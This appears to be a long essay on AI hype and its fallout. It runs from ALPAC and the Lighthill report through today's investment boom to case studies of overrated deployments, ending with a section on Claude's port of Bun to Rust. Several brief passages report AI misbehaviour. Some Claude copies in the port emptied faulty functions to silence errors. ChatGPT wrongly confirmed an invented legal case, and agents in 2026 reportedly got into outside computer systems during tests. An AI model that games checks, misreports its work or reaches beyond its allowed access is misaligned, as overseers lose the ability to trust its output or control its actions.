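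There was also no shortage of translators. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reports that one government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The ALPAC committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. The failed promise explains why the agencies wanted a review, but the surplus of cheap translators explains much of the verdict, which might have gone against even a considerably better machine.

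The $20 million often cited for American spending on machine translation research is probably too high. Hutchins examined ALPAC's own accounts and estimated a total closer to $12–13 million. The larger figure included $59,000 for the committee itself, nearly $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that few people even then considered machine translation, and Air Force money that seems to have gone largely to computer equipment.

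Some projects also ended before ALPAC reported, while others continued for years afterwards. Those at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Wayne State continued until 1972 and Texas until 1975. Hutchins nevertheless holds ALPAC responsible for ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, and recalls that an interest in machine translation became "something to keep quiet about". The damage to the field's reputation went beyond what the committee had asked for. ALPAC recommended more support for computational linguistics, and Pierce wanted it on a fairly large scale because experiments with miniature models of language had proved so deceptive.

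### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by four other scientists. Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to be a bridge between the two. He found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C but very little in B, and he thought that without B there was no single field of AI to fund.

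Inflated promises were part of his evidence. He noted that respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, and he thought it wise to compare earlier predictions with what had happened. He also gave a technical explanation for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows far faster than a program's store of them.

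Suppose a program must find the five facts in its store that together prove a theorem. The number of ways to choose five facts from n is

C(n, 5) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) / 120.

For 100 facts, that is about 75 million groups. A computer that checks a million groups a second, which would have been very fast in 1973, needs 75 seconds. For 1,000 facts, it is about 8.25 trillion groups, and the same computer needs more than three months. Ten times as many facts therefore take about 110,000 times as long to check. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about four times as many facts in the same 75 seconds. A method that works on a toy problem may therefore be useless on a real one.

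McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics are meant to reduce it. In the example, a rule of thumb that rules out all but 50 of the 1,000 facts leaves about 2.1 million groups, which take two seconds to work through. Lighthill had pointed out that heuristics contained human experience of the problem, so much of the intelligence came from people. McCarthy thought this missed the point, because finding out how to represent such knowledge in a machine was a large part of the research that Lighthill's three categories left out.

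The two men mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed about whether the remaining problem was worth paying for.

McCarthy conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" so far. He wished that inventors of all-purpose methods would express their hopes more guardedly, since some had published predictions that failed. He also bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978 and lost. A fuller answer to Lighthill came in 2017, when AlphaZero learned by playing against itself which moves were worth considering.

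The report had causes besides failed promises. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill before he began, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He would probably have disliked category B even if its researchers had made modest claims. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The Royal Society (2025) also mentions the council's steering but finds Lighthill's conclusions clear, however much the council influenced him.

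British AI shrank but did not disappear. Work continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, but the next major programme came only after a review in September 1982. Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, claimed that year that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by sidelining Michie.

### What DARPA stopped paying for

In the 1960s, DARPA gave a few well-connected laboratories money with few conditions. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the example of Project MAC at MIT, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. By the mid-1970s, the agency wanted military applications.

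Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues' escalating promises, but Congress had also changed the rules. The Mansfield Amendment, usually dated to 1969 (Haigh says 1973), restricted military funding to research with a direct military purpose. Its supporters worried about the Pentagon's power over universities during the Vietnam War, a concern unrelated to whether AI worked. According to the National Research Council, SRI, the Californian institute that built the robot Shakey, drew heavy criticism when its funder's expectations changed, despite its achievements in planning and machine vision.

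Comparing AI's share of DARPA's computing budget before and after the cuts could help separate the two causes. That share should have fallen if DARPA had lost patience with AI in particular, whereas other basic research should have been cut about as much if the law was mainly responsible. This comparison would be better evidence than Moravec's memory of what officials said.

The speech programme shows how a project can meet its targets and still disappoint. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year effort to build systems that understood speech from a limited vocabulary. Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems when the programme ended in 1976, although in the popular version of the story DARPA felt duped and cancelled a contract with the university, worth $3 million a year, in 1974. One of the two systems, HARPY, came closest to the original goals, partly because its builders had programmed in what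 a speaker was likely to say. DARPA had hoped for a system that could take spoken orders from a pilot, and HARPY was far from that.

### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to about 3,500 by mid-1978, or roughly 23% a year. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books over the decade.

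These figures are good evidence that people did not lose interest in AI, but weaker evidence about money, because joining a society costs little and members need not be doing research. A laboratory could lose half its staff while the number of curious programmers tripled. Haigh's own explanation allows for this. He says the cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories whose staff later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people came to remember those laboratories' bad years as the whole field's. His count doesn't show that nobody was hurt, but it does contradict the last step of the 1984 chain reaction, in which serious research ends.

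### Expert systems, Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Haigh does accept a later winter, and blames a bubble of hype for "the real AI Winter in the late 1980s". The bubble grew from expert systems, which were programs packed with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Lighthill had approved of this approach because he had noticed that programs built this way succeeded. The builders of expert systems interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into rules of the form "if this, then that".

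The best-known expert system, XCON, came from Carnegie Mellon and checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. One of its rules might add a cabinet if an order included a disk drive and no cabinet had room for it. One common figure for the company's savings is $40 million over six years, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives an estimated $40 million a year. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on in-house departments.

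XCON succeeded, but other companies often had problems that were less suited to rules. Expert systems could not learn, so people had to rewrite the rules whenever the products or the facts changed. The systems could also make absurd mistakes on unusual cases that no rule covered. By the early 1990s even XCON had become too expensive to maintain.

Symbolics and the other makers of Lisp machines had a different problem, which was competition from cheaper workstations made by Sun and others. Soon desktop computers could run rule-based programs too. Customers who were happy with expert systems had as much reason to switch as those who were disappointed. The collapse of the Lisp machine market is therefore poor evidence that customers had stopped believing in AI, although many did at about the same time.

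Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build computers that users could talk to and that would draw logical conclusions using many processors in parallel. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, which brought money back to the field that Lighthill had discouraged. The Japanese researchers did build parallel machines that ran logic programs, but industry had little use for them, and ordinary processors were improving quickly. The New York Times reported in 1992 that the project was ending after spending more than $400 million without meeting many of its goals. The project fits the common story of funding collapsing after failed promises better than the Lisp machines do, although the government had planned to fund it for ten years and largely did.

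### Gartner's hype cycle

The research firm Gartner has turned this pattern into a general curve. Jackie Fenn, one of its analysts, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. The curve plots expectations of a technology against time, in five stages:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A breakthrough or demonstration attracts attention, often before there is a product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** A few successes get wide publicity, and buyers expect the same everywhere.
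3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Projects fail, the press loses interest and weaker suppliers close.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** The remaining users work out what the technology is good for.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Ordinary buyers adopt it, with realistic expectations.

Expert systems are easy to fit to the hype cycle, with XCON as the trigger, a peak near 1985, a trough after that, and rule-based software later becoming a routine part of business systems. Lisp machines went through the same boom but never recovered. An investor in 1988 who trusted the hype cycle would have expected both to recover.

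Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, is one of several people who have checked the curve against real technologies. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he went through Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies. He found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies, among them cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through the curve's stages even somewhat predictably. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart. Some of those may have vanished only because Gartner renamed them or moved them to another chart, so the count probably overstates the failures.

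The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall out of favour never recover. Harro van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) and found that the hypes differed considerably in shape. So disappointment often follows excitement, but recovery is much less dependable.

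Gartner's hype cycle curve also has no units, which makes it hard to tell when a technology has reached a stage. Gartner placed generative AI in the trough of disillusionment in 2025, but investment then rose faster than ever.

### How today's boom compares

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the first-quarter results. Even adjusted for inflation, that is more than 200 times what all companies together spent on AI in 1985. Some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but most of the increase is for AI.

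Revenue has grown quickly too. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, though an August report had said only that it was above $40 billion. If both high figures are right, the two laboratories together take in about $135 billion a year. The four companies are spending $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. If these last five years on average, they will lose $145 billion in value each year, not counting the cost of electricity and staff.

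The comparison is rough because the four companies earn money from AI in other ways, such as better advertising, and the laboratories pay much of their revenue straight to cloud companies as rent. Annualised revenue is also a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not money already received. Still, the calculation shows that the boom depends on further growth. Customers' results are mixed so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on operating profit, roughly the same share as a year earlier.

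In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that share prices looked stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI, and that markets were exposed if expectations of AI became less optimistic. In December it added that spending on AI infrastructure might exceed $5 trillion over five years, by industry estimates, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, was calmer, saying that the leading companies had earnings, unlike many in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Both views can be right, because a profitable company can still be overpriced, and if it is, debt spreads the losses to lenders.

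In February 2026 investors feared the damage AI might do if it succeeded. Citrini Research, a small firm that studies the economy, published a scenario set in 2028 in which AI works so well that highly paid office workers lose their jobs in large numbers, default on their mortgages and bring down the stock market. Millions of people saw it. On 23 February the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell. Shares in IBM and Datadog, which seemed vulnerable to AI, dropped, while shares in the grocer Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. Investors were also worried about tariffs that day, so the scenario can't explain the whole fall, and economists continued to dispute the scenario itself.

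The scenario was a story about the future and included no new test of any AI system, so its effect on prices suggests that investors were very unsure what AI was worth. It also describes a kind of crash that is absent from the history of AI winters, when funders withdrew because the machines did too little. Citrini's readers sold shares because AI might do too much.

The current AI boom most clearly resembles earlier ones in its dependence on a few sources of money. Haigh thinks that relying on a handful of sponsors made early AI fragile, and four companies now fill the role DARPA once had. Chip makers also face a version of the Lisp machine problem, because a cheaper way to do the same work could hurt them even if demand for AI keeps growing. In January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said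 had been cheap to train. So far, cheaper AI has led customers to use more of it. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

The biggest difference from earlier booms is what the systems can do. In 1966 nobody could show ALPAC a useful machine translation that didn't need an editor, and in 1973 the best robots struggled to tell simple objects apart. Today's models have paying customers in many fields and have solved problems that people had tried and failed to solve. Investors could still lose a great deal, because a useful technology can attract more money than it will ever earn back. But a fall in share prices would be weak evidence that the models had failed, just as the end of Symbolics was weak evidence against Lisp. Anyone with a trained model and a computer to run it could keep using it.

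## Deploying systems and cutting staff on the strength of the claim

Investors who overrate an AI system lose money, but when a hospital or an employer overrates one, the losses fall on patients, customers and staff, who seldom had any say in the purchase. The mistake usually builds up gradually. A system does well on a test, so managers conclude that it can do the job the test resembles, and then assume that it can do the job every time. Checking its work now looks like a waste of money, so they remove the people who did the checking. They often do this before anyone has counted how many mistakes the system makes on the real job, and it may leave nobody to count them.

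### Why 99% may not be enough

If a system gets each step of a job right with probability p, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, its chance of finishing n steps without a mistake is p^n.

| Right on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A system that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right would score nearly the same on a test of single steps, but on an unaided 100-step job the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds.

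If a reviewer catches and fixes nine in ten of the errors made by a system that gets 99% of steps right, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing a 100-step job without error rises from 37% to 90%. A company that sees 90% success in a trial with reviewers, and then dismisses them because the trial went well, should expect its success rate to fall to 37%.

The formula's assumptions can be wrong, so it may underestimate or overestimate how many jobs a system will finish. For example, a system might get every step wrong on one job in 100 and make no mistakes on the others, in which case it would average 99% on steps and also finish 99% of its jobs. An agent that tests its own work may recover from errors, while one that builds on an early mistake may make many more. So a company can't work out reliability from a score on single steps and has to measure it on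 whole jobs.

That takes more jobs than most trials include. A system that fails on 1% of jobs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure (0.99^300). A manager who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 consecutive successes. Thirty successes only show that the rate is probably below 10%.

The same problem affects METR's estimates of the length of task that agents can complete half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's results fitted fairly well with a constant chance of failure in each minute of work. On that simple model, an agent that completes half of its ten-hour tasks would complete 90% of tasks lasting an hour and a half and 99% of tasks lasting about nine minutes.

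### Watson and the sepsis alarm

IBM's computer Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then gave the name to Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York helped to train. In a study at a hospital in Bangalore, the program's advice matched the specialists' in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A South Korean study of 656 patients with colon cancer found only 49% agreement. Local guidelines and insurance rules probably explain some of the difference. Neither study measured whether patients who got Watson's recommendations lived longer.

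In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe recommendations by its Watson cancer program. One was to give a drug that can cause serious bleeding to a man who was already bleeding severely. The man was an invented test case, and STAT did not report harm to a real patient. But the trainers had also used invented patients to train the program, so it had learned a few specialists' preferences more than the results of treatment. IBM clearly overclaimed, since winning a quiz is little evidence that a program can treat cancer. Bad management played a larger part at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million on a separate Watson project and then shelved it. University auditors criticised how the centre had bought and paid for the work, and expressly gave no opinion on the technology.

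The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, is a better-measured case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

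Epic's own documents gave an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare, while the Michigan figure was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, but accuracy is a different measure. A model that never raised an alarm would have classified 93% of these hospital stays correctly.

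At the alarm setting Michigan used, the model raised alarms in about 7,000 hospital stays, of which about 840 (12%) involved sepsis. It caught a third of sepsis cases and missed about 1,700. Only 183 of the flagged stays involved sepsis that doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

A member of the research team nevertheless said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, whereas the researchers used a clinical definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion. Epic's reported score was correct, but for a slightly different task from the one hospitals needed, and many hospitals didn't check. They could have run the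 model for a few months with its alarms off and compared its scores with patients' outcomes.

Results elsewhere varied enough to make such a trial worthwhile. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is as good as Epic had promised.

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% was 14 at one site and 37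 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get too many false alarms or miss most cases. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If the training programmes had followed his advice, they would have stopped producing new radiologists around 2021.

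American radiology programmes instead offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

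Reading images is a smaller part of a radiologist's job than outsiders tend to think. In one study that Mousa cites, it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and much of the rest went on talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Many of the approved AI products look for only one condition in one type of scan. And when reading a scan gets quicker and cheaper, doctors may order more of them.

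The forecast may have done some harm. In a survey of British medical students published in 2020, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology, though they may have chosen differently when the time came.

Hinton was closer to the truth about the narrow task of reading scans. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group. In the AI group, software rated the cancer risk in each mammogram, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones, so a person still looked at every image. The AI group had 29% more cancers detected, and its radiologists did 44% less reading.

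### Cruise's five million miles

In August 2023 California let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which normally called for pulling over, so the car then drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

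California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had withheld footage of the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been frank about it, so bad management explains much of the collapse.

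But Cruise had also claimed more than it could know. Earlier in 2023, it announced that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. A million miles may be enough to compare minor collisions, but Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death. The RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Cruise had driven about five million by the time of the accident. A slower expansion would have exposed fewer people to the fault, though it might not have revealed it, because cars rarely encounter a pedestrian thrown into their path by another vehicle.

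Its rival Waymo expanded more slowly and has a much better safety record. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have. The researchers work for the company, but they published their method in a journal, and regulators receive the crash reports. The cars had not driven enough miles to support a firm conclusion about deaths.

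### Chatbots in place of customer service staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, froze hiring for everyone except engineers in December 2023. It later announced that a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology was handling two-thirds of customer service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* repeats these figures, which measure how much work the chatbot did but not how well it did it.

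In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company was hiring people again. He admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person.

Siemiatkowski attributed the fall in Klarna's staff numbers to people leaving and not being replaced, and much of the customer service work was already outsourced, so the common account that Klarna replaced its staff with AI and then had to take them back is overstated. Gizmodo reports that the workforce had fallen from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024, but 2,000 seems to have been a target, since Klarna reported about 3,400 employees at the end of that year. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski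 also denied turning against AI and called the change a shift in priorities. By November 2025 Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents. The software probably did well on routine questions. Klarna's mistake was to judge the service by its cost, and a trial that also tracked how satisfied customers were with the handling of harder problems might have shown this earlier.

Commonwealth Bank in Australia made a simpler mistake. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new voice bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed its AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the union disputed this and took the case to the workplace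 tribunal. The union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

In August the bank apologised and let the 45 workers stay. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", which doesn't explain much. The bank could have avoided the error without a theory of intelligence, because it had a record of every call and could have kept the staff until the number of callers waiting for a person had stayed low for several months. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the cuts were a cynical way to save money, as the union had an interest in claiming, or an oversight, as suited the bank.

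### Court filings that cite invented cases

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a list of court cases worldwide that involve material invented by AI. The list had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025.

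Some later cases involved large firms and specialist software. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two firms to pay about $31,000 over a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other. They put it into the brief without checking it, and each firm could assume that the other had checked it.

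Even with a much better tool, someone would still have needed to check the citations, which takes a few minutes each. If 99% of the tool's citations were right and errors were independent, a brief with 27 citations would have a 24% chance of containing at least one bad one.

Some sellers of legal software encouraged lawyers to trust it by advertising citations free of "hallucinations", meaning material invented by the model. When Stanford researchers tested leading products in 2024, they found false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. But lawyers already had a duty to read the cases they cited, so most of these failures look like ordinary negligence. Nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI, so Charlotin's list can't show how often they go wrong. More recent models may also produce fewer hallucinations.

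### Cutting staff before the evidence is in

Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026), they report that 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, described by Tom's Hardware, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce their headcount at least somewhat within two years, but only 32% of executives thought their organisation was good at combining people with AI.

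Some of these cuts may have little to do with AI. According to People Matters, 59% of 1,000 hiring managers surveyed by Resume.org said they attributed job cuts to AI because this "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to a tight budget. Such companies add to the apparent evidence that AI is replacing workers, even though they have not tried to replace anyone with it.

The cuts have not obviously paid off. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reports that 80% had reduced their workforce, but that these reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment. This doesn't show that the cuts were harmful. It may be too early to see the benefit, and companies already in trouble may be more likely to make cuts.

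A researcher whose team analysed millions of job reviews and thousands of company financial reports makes a bolder claim in Fortune (2026), arguing that layoffs made in the name of AI cancel out the expected gain in productivity because they turn the remaining staff against AI. On this account, staff attitudes to AI are one of the best predictors of whether it makes a company more productive. This is plausible, because people who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to teach a machine how to do them. But the claim has the same problem, since a badly run company could have both unhappy staff and poor results for other reasons.

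Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* cites a 2025 survey in which 55% of businesses that had laid people off because of AI admitted to making wrong decisions about the layoffs. In another survey, of 600 personnel managers who had made such layoffs, only 8.4% said the restructuring had delivered the promised results. Orgvue, the company behind the 55% figure, sells workforce-planning software, so it profits if employers believe that they plan badly.

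An employer who expects AI to improve can save money without layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled, as Klarna did. This is easier to reverse than dismissing people who know the work.

### Faster work and smaller results

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people. Of these, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, and 37% saw an effect on operating profit. In 2025, 32% had expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had, and the share expecting a decline over the next year had risen to 39%.

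The 80% measures how productive people feel. In an early 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own speed.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) avoids this problem by counting what programmers produced. It combines public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Current non-users would have been a risky comparison group, because many of them may use AI privately.

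| What they counted | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code, combine it and decide when it is ready. Their model treats AI's output and human effort as poor substitutes for each other. In a simplified version that gives the two equal weight, the output Y of one stage depends on the amount of code X and the human effort H as follows:

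Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponents follow from the estimated degree of substitution. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 while H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise Y only to 1.26. A company that cuts its reviewers therefore reduces H, the input that limits Y.

A 30% increase in releases is still large by the standards of most new technologies. The figure is also incomplete, because the most autonomous agents can't release software themselves, and Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for them. But more software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Most of the four large app marketplaces studied had more new apps, but none showed an increase in the total use of new apps during the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps are poor or people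 haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which may account for some of the benefit.

Solow's paradox is an older version of this puzzle. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that John Graham, who helps run a survey of American finance chiefs, had made the same comparison and called AI's productivity gains "more of a wish than a realized fact". The gains from computers showed up in the statistics in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around the machines. McKinsey's survey fits this pattern. Among the 6% of respondents who reported the largest financial benefits from AI, nearly three-quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned how it worked, against a quarter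 of the rest. But the survey can't show that the redesign caused the benefits, and McKinsey has an interest in that conclusion because it sells advice on redesigning work.

### The Bun port and the case for going in stages

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year. Claude took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an interested party's account, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner. But outsiders can check some of it. Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer, so the company was already relying on it.

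Sumner first spent three hours with the model working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new code and two others, given only that code, checked it for mistakes. He then ran up to 64 copies at once and watched them. Some interfered with one another's work, and others got rid of error messages by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

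The first complete version didn't work, and at one point it had about 16,000 errors. The project succeeded because Bun already had a set of tests, with more than a million separate checks, that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner added the new code to the main project only after it had passed all of them on every type of computer that Bun supports and he had checked that none had been skipped. He then offered it as a preview before the full release. The preview and later use revealed 19 new faults, and the team has fixed them all.

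Without checks along the way, a job this long would have been expected to fail, but tests and reviewers kept catching errors. An employer who hears only that AI did a year's work in 11 days could easily draw the wrong lesson, since the expensive part of that checking was years of testing by people.

Andrew Kelley has criticized the rewrite, though as the creator of Zig he has his own reason to dislike the change. He opens *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) by recalling that Sumner's early haste led to "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". How easy the new code is to maintain will matter more than how fast Claude wrote it, and that will take years to judge. Depending on one supplier is also a risk. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner, the model used for the port was unavailable because of American export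 controls. A company that had dismissed its engineers on the strength of that model would have been left without the engineers or the model.

Other employers can follow Sumner's sequence even if they lack his tests. They can run a system alongside existing staff without acting on its output, count its errors on complete jobs, then let it handle the easiest cases while keeping enough people to take the work back. This would probably have exposed the sepsis model's false alarms, the calls that Commonwealth Bank's bot didn't prevent, and the drop in quality at Klarna. It is less likely to reveal the risk of rare disasters, such as the one that ended Cruise. Checking the finished work also doesn't protect anyone from what an agent does while producing it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got into outside computer systems during tests or training, so a staged trial also has to limit what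 the system can access.

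## What a declaration sets off in contracts, company promises and government policy

Declaring that AGI has arrived usually has no legal effect. OpenAI was an exception for almost seven years, because some of the rights it had sold to Microsoft, its largest investor, would have ended once OpenAI built AGI. The two companies changed the test for AGI more than once and then dropped it, more for financial reasons than because of what any model could do.

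### The AGI clause

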